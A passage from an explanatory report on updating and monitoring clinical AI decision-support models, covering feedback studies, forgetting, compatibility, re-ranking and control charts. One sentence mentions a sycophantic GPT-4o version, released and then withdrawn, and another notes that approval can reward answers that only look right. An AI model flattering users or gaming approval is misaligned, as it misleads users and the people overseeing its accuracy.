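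In this study, the people who corrected the program also believed it was learning, so the effects of correcting and believing couldn't be separated. The researchers' follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), separated them. In its first experiment, 107 people used the same face detector, with its accuracy held at 80%. Some corrected the detector's boxes, while others only marked them right or wrong. Within each group, only some people were told that the program would learn.

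According to the abstract, corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but this experiment's results are weaker. The difference in perceived accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, and there was no significant difference in trust. The only significant difference was that people who made corrections were more likely to think the program had got worse over time. Whether people believed the program was learning made no detectable difference. The experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication.

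The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a program that decided whether a paragraph came from a history or a computer science textbook. It listed the five words that had most influenced its decision, and some participants replaced these with words they thought more relevant. Choosing relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, unlike judging whether a box contains a face. The researchers detected no effect of feedback on trust or perceived accuracy in these two experiments. Honeycutt and colleagues propose that correcting an obvious mistake draws attention to the program's faults, while giving an opinion feels more like shaping the program. They acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly, and that only the text program explained its decisions, which could also account for the difference.

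All groups in the two text experiments, including people who gave no feedback, came to think the program was getting more accurate, even though its accuracy stayed at 80%. This may be the more worrying result for decision support, because a nurse who wrongly believes the alerts have improved may check them less and accept more of the wrong ones. If she loses confidence after correcting many false alarms, she may start to dismiss alerts that are right. In both cases, the feedback she gives could change without any change in the model.

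### Whether the usual remedies work

Having several people judge each case would make the individual labels more accurate but would hardly improve the ward's estimate of precision. Suppose three clinicians mark every alert independently, each with the error rates from the start of this section, and the majority decides. The share of right alerts they mark as wrong falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the share of wrong alerts they accept falls from 30% to 21.6%, so the number of mistaken marks drops from 28 to about 17. But a larger share of the remaining mistakes are wrong alerts marked as right. The majority still accepts about 83 of the 140 alerts, which gives an apparent precision of 59%, barely better than the 60% from a single clinician, for three times the work.

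Reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues found that different people's verdicts on the same programs correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with whether the programs worked (0.49). When reviewers make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

To reduce automation bias, a hospital can ask clinicians for their own judgement before they see the advice. If half of the 21 wrongly accepted alerts were accepted only because the computer had raised them, this would lower the apparent precision to about 53%. It wouldn't help with patients who look ill to everyone. It also takes time, and a nurse shouldn't have to fill in a form before she can see an urgent alert. The hospital could instead ask for these judgements on a random sample of patients.

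Even if such a sample included unflagged patients, it could give a poor estimate of sensitivity, because missed cases are so rare that a few wrong judgements can outnumber them. Among 100 unflagged patients, only three or four would deteriorate. If clinicians recognised 90% of those but also wrongly expected 5% of the others to deteriorate, they would name about eight patients. Applying that rate to all 860 unflagged patients would give an estimate of 69 missed cases instead of 30.

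Checking marks against outcomes is the only one of these remedies that can expose a mistake everyone shares. If the hospital knows its clinicians' error rates, it can rearrange the earlier formula:

precision = (apparent precision − b) / (1 − a − b)

With the ward's figures, this is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. The hospital could estimate a and b by investigating 100 randomly chosen alerts in depth. That would also give it a direct estimate of precision, accurate to about 5 points either way, but knowing a and b lets it keep correcting the marks in later months without another investigation, provided the clinicians' habits don't change. If they begin to accept 40% of the wrong alerts and the hospital still assumes 30%, the corrected figure will be 58% instead of 50%.

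Where alerts have changed the outcomes, the hospital could use the outcomes of patients whose alerts it withheld at random. It could also ask a panel to review the notes, though the panel would again be giving an opinion. This remedy works best where the truth is available and the advice can't have changed it. Wen and colleagues could train on true correctness because a program either passes its full set of tests or doesn't.

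Finally, a hospital can give more weight to the people who are most often right. If reviewers err independently and equally often in both directions, the best weight for each is

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A nurse who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one nurse of the first kind can outvote five of the second. But an accuracy record takes a long time to build up. A nurse whose true accuracy is 75% has about a 9% chance of getting at least 18 of her first 20 marks right, and so appearing at least 90% accurate.

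The record also has to be based on outcomes, because a hospital that scores nurses by how often they agree with their colleagues will penalise the one nurse who recognises a false alarm that everyone else accepts. And because a record describes the past, a weight based on morning readings would give a tired radiologist too much influence by noon. Mou and colleagues' results suggest that adjusting for the time of day could correct much of this error when the pattern is regular and strong. They also point out that a system which stops consulting a tired expert has no evidence of when she has recovered, so it should occasionally refer a case to her anyway. They warn that managers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and want them used only to decide who should judge a case.

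## What an update can break

Training a model on new cases can make it worse at cases it used to get right, even if every label is correct. An update that raises average accuracy can also introduce errors for people the old version assessed correctly.

### Why new cases can erase old knowledge

Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on older kinds of cases when a model learns from newer ones. It happens because different kinds of cases share the same parameters. Suppose the ward uses a very simple model that adds up percentage points:

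risk = w₁ × (breathing fast) + w₂ × (recent surgery)

The ward has only admitted medical patients, and those who breathe fast have a 50% risk of deteriorating, so w₁ is 50 and w₂ is 0. Then it starts to admit surgical patients, who often breathe fast because they are in pain. Those who do have a risk of only 20%. The developers update the model on these new cases alone, using gradient descent with squared error as the loss. Every patient in the new data is surgical and breathes fast, so each step lowers both weights by the same amount, until w₁ is 35 and w₂ is −15. The model now gives these surgical patients the correct risk, but it gives medical patients who breathe fast a risk of 35%, when their true risk is still 50%.

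| Update | w₁ | w₂ | Surgical patients (true risk 20%) | Medical patients (true risk 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| New cases only | 35 | −15 | 20% | 35% |
| New cases, equal penalty on changing either weight | 40 | −10 | 30% | 40% |
| New cases and replayed old cases | 50 | −30 | 20% | 50% |

Weights of 50 and −30 would have been right for everyone, but they fit the surgical cases no better than 35 and −15 do. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2023 showing that forgetting can occur even when a single model could fit all the tasks.

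Replay means mixing old cases into the new training data. In the example, even a small share of medical patients would eventually bring w₁ back to 50. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that mixing in old samples prevents strong forgetting in a toy model with one old and one new cluster of answers. Retraining from scratch on all past records is the fullest form of replay. However, the hospital has to keep those records, and they have to still be true.

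A developer who can't keep old records can instead penalise changes to the parameters:

loss on new cases + λ × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

If every F is 1 and λ is 1, the model's predictions are off by 10 points for both groups, as the table shows. With a larger λ, the model stays more accurate for medical patients but learns less about surgical ones. Researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off. Elastic weight consolidation reduces it by setting each Fᵢ according to how much the old cases depend on that weight. No medical patient had surgery, so F would be zero for w₂, and the model could reach the weights 50 and −30 without any old records. Parameters in real networks rarely divide so neatly between kinds of cases, because most matter a little to many kinds.

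### Storing decisions instead of changing the model

Mazzoni and Failla's iRAG system keeps its language model fixed and stores people's decisions as precedents, so adding a new one doesn't overwrite what the system already learned. But an old precedent can still mislead the model if the right answer has changed, and the same trade-off between keeping old knowledge and adapting to new decisions arises when iRAG chooses which precedents to retrieve.

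iRAG multiplies a precedent's similarity score by a constant, λ, for every newer record. In the tests, λ was either 1 (no discount) or 0.99861, which halves a score after about 500 newer records. With the discount, a precedent with a similarity of 0.95 and 1,000 newer records behind it scores about 0.24, so it ranks below yesterday's precedent with a similarity of 0.75. iRAG considers only records with a similarity of at least 0.7 before the discount, and puts the five with the highest scores after it into the prompt. It can therefore still find a very old precedent if nothing newer is relevant.

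A separate measure tracks how often iRAG agrees with people:

agreement = Σ λ^(v − k) × δₖ / Σ λ^(v − k)

Here v is the number of comparisons so far, and δₖ is 1 if iRAG's answer in comparison k matched the person's final decision and 0 otherwise. This λ is independent of the one for precedents. With λ = 0.9, three agreements followed by a disagreement would give 0.71, slightly below the plain average of 0.75, because the latest comparison counts most. Agreement determines how much authority iRAG has.

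| Level | What iRAG does | When it changes level |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Answers silently while a person decides | Starts to contest decisions when agreement exceeds 0.70 after at least 30 comparisons |
| Contester | Shows the person its disagreements and precedents | Decides alone above 0.80; returns to observing below 0.55 |
| Decider | Decides, and asks a person if it lacks evidence | Returns to observing if errors that people flag push agreement below 0.55 |

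A decider's answers are no longer compared with a person's independent decisions, so its measured agreement changes only when someone flags an error. It could keep its authority for months because of old comparisons. Mazzoni and Failla therefore had a simulated chief executive, who was always right, decide the first 100 tickets of each quarter.

Their test used 2,000 invented customer-support tickets spread over four quarters. From the second quarter on, either 10% or 40% of the tickets closely resembled earlier ones but had a new correct answer because the product had changed. The other simulated users were a specialist reliable on one topic and an intern who gave the previous quarter's answer to changed tickets. The ranges in the table cover runs with and without fading in the agreement measure.

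| Changed tickets per quarter | Old precedents | Error on changed tickets | Error on stable tickets | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full weight | 34.1% | 3.2–3.5% | 5.5–5.8% |
| 10% | Discounted | 25.2–26.2% | 5.5–6.1% | 7.0–7.6% |
| 40% | Full weight | 25.5–27.1% | 2.7–3.2% | 9.5–10.4% |
| 40% | Discounted | 22.9–23.3% | 3.9–5.0% | 9.6–10.5% |

With 10% of tickets changing, the discount cut errors on changed tickets by about 8 to 9 percentage points and raised errors on stable ones by about 2.5. But only 150 of the 2,000 tickets had changed, so it prevented 12 or 13 errors per run and caused 43 to 49. With 40% changing, it prevented 16 to 23 errors and caused 18 to 26, which nearly cancels out. In general, a discount lowers the total error only if

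share of changed cases > harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm is the added error on stable cases and benefit is the reduction on changed ones. The figures for the 10% test put this break-even point at about 23% of all tickets. An organisation couldn't simply adopt that number, because the benefit per changed ticket was much smaller in the 40% test.

These errors are all measured against known right answers, but how much iRAG is allowed to decide alone depends on its agreement with people, who can be wrong. Gradually giving old comparisons less weight increased the share of tickets iRAG decided alone by 5 to 8 percentage points, and in the 40% test this raised the total error by about 0.9 points.

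The three levels of authority helped when a lot was changing. A simpler version without them had a total error of 14.0% in the 40% test, compared with 9.5% to 10.5% for iRAG. It let the model decide 60% of the tickets, about twice as many as iRAG. In the 10% test, the simpler version did as well as iRAG's best settings.

The simulated users were unusually cooperative. When iRAG contested a decision, they accepted its answer whenever another call to the same language model rated that answer correct, whereas real users would have to judge for themselves. The same model also scored the final results. It marked as correct 23% of 1,077 answers identical to responses the dataset labels as wrong, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

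### Right answers that become wrong

An update can upset what users have learned about when to trust a model, even if its average accuracy improves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who relies on a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital. It is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but makes new errors on exactly those patients. The paper measures this kind of disruption as

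compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the ward replaces a model that is correct for 900 of 1,000 patients with one that is correct for 920. If the update corrected 20 mistakes and made no new ones, compatibility is 1. If it corrected 70 mistakes and made 50 new ones, the new model is correct for 850 of the 900 patients the old model got right, so compatibility is 850/900, or 0.94.

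The researchers tested the effect with a game played by online workers. An assistant labelled 150 objects as defective or not, and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer worked out for them, but they earned nothing for doing so. The assistant failed on a particular kind of object, such as blue squares, so workers made money only by learning which kind it was.

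After 75 objects, some workers got an update that raised their assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. They earned more when the update only removed errors, but when it introduced errors on new kinds of objects, they earned less than workers whose assistant had stayed at 80%.

The payments explain why. A worker who knows exactly where the old version fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per object (0.80 × 4). If all the new version's errors fall on objects where she has learned to trust the system, and she doesn't change her habits, she earns 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). The workers' results levelled off again as they learned the new pattern, but they saw the result of every choice immediately. A doctor who hears about a readmission weeks later would take much longer to adjust.

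Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The AUC rose in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. Many of the correct predictions from a model trained on 200 cases are probably luck, so replacing a well-trained model should cause less disruption than this.

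Their remedy counts some errors twice:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

A small weight on compatibility (λ) made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy substantially. A second method tested was to train the new version to match the old one's probabilities, but this makes it copy the old version's mistakes too.

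Different new mistakes matter to different users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the penalty to each user. In one test, choosing the best version for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average, but by 60.5% for one user and 3.9% for another. These "users" were categories such as "wife" and "unmarried", so the test doesn't show whether real people would notice the difference.

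### Predictions that flip when a model is retrained

Retraining a model can change individual predictions even without new data. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues (2022), cited in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, retrained a clinical model on the same data and found that individual patients' predictions changed while the AUC did not.

*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes over repeated retraining. The researchers used four datasets of glucose readings from a total of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted whether a week would be high-risk, defined as one with more than three episodes of very high blood sugar lasting at least three hours. The researchers split each dataset into six periods and compared four ways of updating the model. The table gives average results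 from their analysis by sex. "Arbitrariness" reflects how much predictions for the same person vary between models trained on different random samples of the data.

| Training data for each update | AUC | Arbitrariness | Gap in sensitivity between boys and girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Latest period only | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Random sample of all past periods | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
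| All past data | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The random sample was about the size of one period, yet it gave a better AUC than the latest period alone. Old records therefore seem to have helped mainly by adding variety. The extra volume seems to have made predictions more consistent but done little for the AUC.

Between one version and the next, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped. On a ward with 1,000 patients a month, a 5% flip rate would give 50 patients a different answer only because of the update. Among people from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The figures were 5.2% for girls and 4.2% for boys, but with 496 participants, a gap of one percentage point is only two or three people.

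Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest period alone consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their results by age support this, with a sensitivity gap of 0.17 compared with 0.12 for retraining on all past data, but in their results by sex, the latest period alone gave the smallest gap of the four methods. The fairest method apparently depends on which groups are compared. The model was also weak, with AUCs of about 0.6, and a stronger one might change its predictions less often.

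The researchers also tried withholding predictions for patients who were unlike those in the training data. This can protect people from unreliable advice, but it affected people from lower-income households more. Of these people, 8.4% had more than a tenth of their weekly predictions withheld, compared with 5.3% of people from higher-income households.

### Patients who drop off the list

An update can also harm patients when it adds a useful new input that only some of them have. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* simulated this with 78,475 visits to an emergency department. Three hours after a patient arrived, the original model used information such as age, vital signs and urgency to predict whether the hospital would admit them. By then, 83% of patients had laboratory results. The researchers compared two updates trained on the same patients, one using only the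 old inputs and one also using the laboratory results. Each update put the 20% of patients with the highest scores on an alert list.

| | Old inputs | Laboratory results added | Laboratory results and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients without results who were on the list | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| All admitted patients who were on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Precision of the list | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |

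Adding the laboratory results improved the usual measures, with the AUC rising from 0.767 to 0.802 and the list including more of the patients whom the hospital later admitted. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, about 889 in each test, the number on the list fell from 167 to 38. The researchers repeated the study at a second hospital, writing down their hypotheses before training any model there, and the share of such patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

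Most of this loss came from one added feature, which recorded whether a patient had any results. Doctors order tests for patients they are worried about, so the model learned that an untested patient is probably at lower risk. Adding this feature alone cut the share on the list to 9.6%, but adding the laboratory values without it still cut the share to 11.6%, so leaving it out would not have solved the problem. Older patients were more likely to have had tests, and once the model could use the results, its weight for age fell from 0.55 to 0.41. Older patients without results therefore lost points for their age and gained none from test results.

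The update still overestimated the untested patients' risk, but by less than before. The hospital admitted 22.7% of them, and the average prediction was 33.9% from the old inputs and 26.7% with laboratory results added. A calibration check would therefore have favoured the update. The new list is better for preparing beds, but it is probably worse for noticing patients whom nobody is worried about yet, because a doctor who has ordered blood tests is already paying attention.

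Changes to the model recovered only part of the loss. A loss function that rewards keeping pairs of patients in the right order, adapted from Ötleş, Denton and Wiens (2023), raised the share to 11.3%. Keeping the original model's scores for untested patients raised it only to 13.9%, because tested patients still moved past them. Giving untested patients the same share of the list as they had with the old inputs did work. In practice, this means setting a lower threshold for them. It preserves any unfairness in the earlier list, and it didn't help everyone equally. At the first hospital, the list included 11.7% of admitted Black patients without results, compared with 14.2% under the old inputs.

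These were simulations, so a missing alert doesn't show that a patient was harmed. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and the model may have learned from the tests which patients doctors already intended to admit. The loss was smaller when the model predicted intensive care or death instead. On a list of the top 5%, the share of such patients without results fell from 30.7% to 22.7%, based on only about 24 patients per test.

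### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Developers can teach a language model a new task with supervised training, in which the model copies supplied answers, or with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and gets a reward for good ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much each method makes a model forget. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

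Their explanation is that a new task often has many acceptable solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose the letter-sorting program gives a migraine letter a 60% chance of going to neurology, 20% to the pain clinic and 20% to cardiology, and either of the first two is acceptable. Reinforcement learning that rewards acceptable answers removes cardiology and keeps the other two in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Supervised training on the records of a clerk who always chose the pain clinic moves the program to 100% pain clinic. Both versions are always acceptable, but they differ in their distance from the original, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures:

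KL(new‖old) = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

The distance is 0.22 after reinforcement learning and 1.61 after supervised training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the acceptable solution with the smallest distance.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further on digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. The size of the changes to the parameters accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. (These figures use KL(old‖new), with the distributions the other way round from the proof, but in the digit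 test the other version did almost as well, at 93%.)

The algorithm itself doesn't seem to protect old knowledge. In one experiment, a network forgot less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when the supervised labels were calculated to be the correct ones closest to its existing behaviour. In another test, models trained on their own answers forgot less than models trained on outside answers, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

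*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with supervised training, across several datasets and model families. This was partly because supervised training usually needed a large step size to reach high accuracy on the new task. Smaller steps caused less forgetting but never reached the same accuracy.

Researchers disagree more about what causes forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes it to the size of the parameter changes, which were much larger in supervised training, and suggests that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. But Shenfeld and colleagues found only a weak link between parameter changes and forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) questions their account too. It uses a model of the same type and size on science questions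 and finds that KL divergence alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the network's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

The pattern also has exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with supervised training on a larger Qwen model's answers scored higher on a science test outside its training material than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. A Gemma model trained on the same answers forgot much more widely, probably because the answers were less like its own.

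For a hospital, this suggests that training a language model on clinicians' reports risks more forgetting than training it on its own drafts that clinicians have approved. But Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, while clinicians' approval can also reward answers that only look right. They also say nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest models.

### When the supplier changes the model

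All of this can happen even if an organisation updates nothing itself. Many decision-support products send their text to a language model that runs on a supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces that model, the product's answers may change even though its prompts, thresholds and stored precedents stay the same. Amazon hosts the "fixed" model that iRAG used, so in a real deployment Amazon would control whether it stayed fixed. Bansal and colleagues noted that updates to AI services inside other companies' applications could upset users' expectations. ChatGPT users went through two such changes within days in April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o and then withdrew it.

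Replacing a model can cause problems even if the new one is better. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to score the urgency of each referral letter from 0 to 100 and treats anything above 70 as urgent. If a new version ranks the letters in the same order but scores each one five points higher, every letter that used to score between 66 and 70 becomes urgent. The clinics' queues then change even though nobody at the hospital has changed the system.

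Some suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model, which prevents unannounced changes for as long as that version is available. When the supplier retires that version, the hospital has to move to another model by the supplier's deadline, even if its staff have not finished testing the replacement.

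## Checking and approving updates

The hospital has to find out whether a new version is better before relying on it, whoever made the update. In a repeating cycle, staff watch the system's inputs and outcomes, decide whether a change needs a response, choose a kind of update, test it, release it to a few users and keep the old version ready. On the invented ward, their evidence comes from about 100 deteriorations a month, and from fewer once alerts begin to prevent them.

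### Watching inputs and outcomes

Some variation is normal. If an average of 10% of the ward's 1,000 monthly patients deteriorate, chance alone will put the number between about 81 and 119 in 19 months out of 20. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals monitor their models with control charts, a tool from factory quality control. A control chart plots a figure over time with limits for its normal range, and staff look for a cause when the figure crosses a limit.

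Charts of a model's inputs give the earliest warning but can't show concept drift. Charts of its accuracy can, but accuracy also falls when the mix of patients changes. Feng and colleagues describe methods for telling these two causes apart by comparing the original model with one refitted on data from after the suspected change. If only the mix of patients has changed, and the original model fitted every group of patients well, the two models' predictions should largely match.

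*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients at two Minnesota hospitals need palliative care. Four data scientists take monthly turns checking the model every Monday and Thursday. Each check takes 5 to 10 minutes if nothing is wrong. A web application shows them the predicted risks and all 126 features over the past two weeks, next to the training data.

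The team had planned to collect outcomes too, but other work took priority, so the team can't detect concept drift. The predicted risks stayed nearly constant over two years of monitoring. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a fixed model with steady inputs gives steady predictions no matter how inaccurate they have become.

### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

A chart that judges each month separately can miss a small but lasting change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses until chance no longer explains them well. Suppose the ward wants to know whether its model has started to miss more patients. Staff count the deteriorations among unflagged patients, whose outcomes no alert has changed. They expect 30 a month and want to notice a rise to 36. Each month they calculate

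new sum = old sum + missed patients − 30 − 3

and replace a negative result with zero. The 3 is an allowance, half of the rise they want to notice. It makes the sum tend downwards at 30 missed patients a month and upwards at 36. They investigate when the sum passes 20.

| Month | Missed patients | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 38 | +5 | 5 |
| 4 | 35 | +2 | 7 |
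| 5 | 40 | +7 | 14 |
| 6 | 37 | +4 | 18 |
| 7 | 39 | +6 | 24 |

None of these months is unusual on its own, since a ward with an expected monthly count of 30 will usually have between 19 and 41. The alarm goes off in month 7 because five high months in a row are unlikely.

With a limit of 20, the chart takes about seven months on average to detect a rise to 36 and gives a false alarm about once in 20 years. Lowering the limit to 10 shortens the delay to about four months but increases false alarms to one every two or three years.

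### When users act on the advice

That chart leaves out the flagged patients, because nurses respond to their alerts and change what happens. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) adapts the CUSUM chart so that a hospital can monitor patients at every level of risk. The adapted chart uses only patients who received ordinary care and checks whether their outcomes still match the predictions at each level of predicted risk. Overall accuracy among these patients would be misleading, because clinicians intervene mostly with high-risk patients, and those who remain are mostly low-risk. A comparison among patients with the same predicted risk, such as 50%, depends less on how many of them received an intervention.

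The paper proves that this works under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. An earlier example breaks this condition because nurses respond to 100 of the 140 flagged patients and leave the 40 who look well. Only 20% of those 40 deteriorate, instead of 50%.

The other condition allows such a gap if it stays constant. If the nurses always leave the same sort of patient, a rise from 20% to 30% among those patients means the true risk for the whole group has risen from 50% to 60%. But if the nurses come to trust the alerts more and leave only the 20 healthiest patients, the recorded rate falls even though the model is as good as before. The chart may then give a false alarm.

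In the simplest form of the method, each untreated patient adds the outcome y (1 or 0) minus the expected risk p. The chart shows the largest total, in either direction, over any run of patients that ends with the latest one, patient t:

chart value = max over s of |Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) for i = s to t|

The method tests every possible starting point s because nobody knows when a change began. The expected risks come only from earlier patients' data. To set the limit, a computer simulates outcomes for the same patients many times, assuming the expected risks are still correct. It then chooses a limit that only a set share of the simulated histories would cross, such as 10% over the whole monitoring period. The limit therefore adjusts when clinicians change which patients they treat.

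In one set of simulations, Feng and colleagues made the model go wrong mainly for the patients with the highest predicted risk. The more the simulated clinicians trusted the model, the longer the chart took to detect the fault, because the clinicians treated most of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it. An older method, which weights each untreated patient by the inverse of that patient's probability of going untreated, did not detect the fault at the highest level of trust, even though the researchers gave it the true probabilities.

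The chart was also tested on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic. Monitoring of a fixed version began in December 2019, and the chart gave an alarm in late 2020. A continually retrained version gave no alarm, and its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The comparison is uneven, because monitoring of the retrained version began only in October 2020, months after the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. An AUC of 0.59 is not much better than chance, so a model can pass a calibration check and still be of little use.

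### Deciding whether to act

An alarm doesn't always mean that a model needs retraining. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. During the model's first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. The number jumped in February 2021, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and then averaged 136. In the original group it was 22, so the model's performance had hardly changed for the patients it was built for. The hospital needed to decide whether the wider screening was worth the effort.

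A second Vanderbilt model predicts readmissions. In the last year of the study, the hospital seemed to have fewer readmissions than the model predicted. If the hospital uses the model to judge its quality of care, this trend may reflect better care, and recalibrating the model would remove the evidence of that improvement. If doctors use the predictions to make decisions about individual patients, the same trend means the predicted risks are becoming too high.

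Sometimes the fault is in the data feed. At the Mayo Clinic, troponin tests seemed to become rarer because the laboratory had adopted a new code for them. The team linked the new code to the old feature, and the problem disappeared. Faust advises teams to repair such faults before they consider retraining. A model retrained on the faulty feed would have learned from records in which tested patients appeared untested.

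If the fault is in the model, the smallest repair is recalibration, which changes the percentages but keeps the order of the patients:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The ward's earlier correction for a lower rate of deterioration changed only the intercept a. The slope b corrects predictions that are too extreme. If patients with a predicted risk of 80% deteriorate 70% of the time, and those at 20% deteriorate 30% of the time, then a is 0 and b is 0.61. Recalibration needs far fewer cases than refitting because it estimates only two numbers.

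Recalibration can't help if the model now ranks patients badly. Developers then have to refit the model on newer data or replace it with one that has a different structure or new inputs. These larger changes can correct more faults, but they are also more likely to cause errors in cases the old model got right.

Davis and colleagues note that some licences forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain a vendor's model, leaving hospitals to switch it off or wait for the vendor to update it. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to tell drift from chance. Davis and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could pool their data through existing regional health record exchanges.

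### How slowly the evidence arrives

If the model catches 70 of 100 deteriorating patients, the standard error of its sensitivity is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 4.6 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Halving that interval takes 400 deteriorations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between versions with sensitivities of 70% and 60%, the ward would need about 350 deteriorations for each version if it tested them on separate groups of patients.

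Testing both versions on the same patients is more efficient than using separate groups, because only the patients on whom the versions disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that, of 100 patients, the new version catches 64 of the 70 whom the old one caught and 12 of the 30 whom it missed. The new version catches 76 in all, an improvement of 6 percentage points. The margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 12 for two separate groups of 100, so the improvement could still easily be due to chance.

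Running the new version silently beside the old one can also give misleading results. Nurses still respond to the old version's alerts and prevent half of the deteriorations it catches, so the records include only 35 of the 70 it caught but all 30 it missed. In these records, the old version caught 35 of 65 (54%) and the new one 44 of 65 (68%), so the improvement appears to be 14 percentage points instead of 6.

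A randomly chosen group without alerts avoids this bias, but collecting enough cases takes a long time. If the ward turns off alerts for 10% of its patients, the group will include about 10 deteriorations a month. At that rate, collecting 100 takes ten months and collecting 350 takes almost three years, by which time the hospital may have replaced both versions.

There is also an ethical objection. The hospital's own software estimates that a patient is in danger, and the hospital deliberately doesn't tell the nurse. The patient gains nothing from this and may never have agreed to it.

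One reply is that nobody knows whether alerts help until someone tests them. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) point out in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* that hospitals adopt most risk models because they predict well, without rigorous tests of their effect on patients. Another reply is that a failed update can do more harm than a comparison group. On the invented ward, withholding alerts from 10% of patients leads to three or four more deteriorations a month, while the failed retraining described earlier, after which the alerts stopped, led to 35 more in one month.

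The first reply gets weaker as evidence accumulates that the alerts work. Under the second, some patients would still bear a risk for the benefit of others. An ethics committee could require the hospital to exclude the patients at highest risk and to stop early if the group does badly, but the hospital would then learn little about the excluded patients. The group is hardest to justify years after the alerts are introduced, when the hospital needs it to check its updates.

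### Comparing patients near the threshold

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues propose a way to measure the effect of the alerts without randomly withholding any. A patient with a predicted risk of 24.9% is almost the same as one with 25.1%, but only the second triggers an alert. If patients just above the threshold do better than those just below it, the alert probably helped. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, normally requires a fixed model and threshold. If the hospital keeps updating them, one patient's treatment and outcome can affect the next patient's score.

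One solution is to calculate the score that every version used during the study would have given each patient. Suppose the January version gives a patient a risk of 26% and the June version gives her 23%. Similar patients triggered an alert if they came in January but not if they came in June. A statistical model estimates the outcome with and without an alert for each combination of scores, then averages the results for patients near the current threshold.

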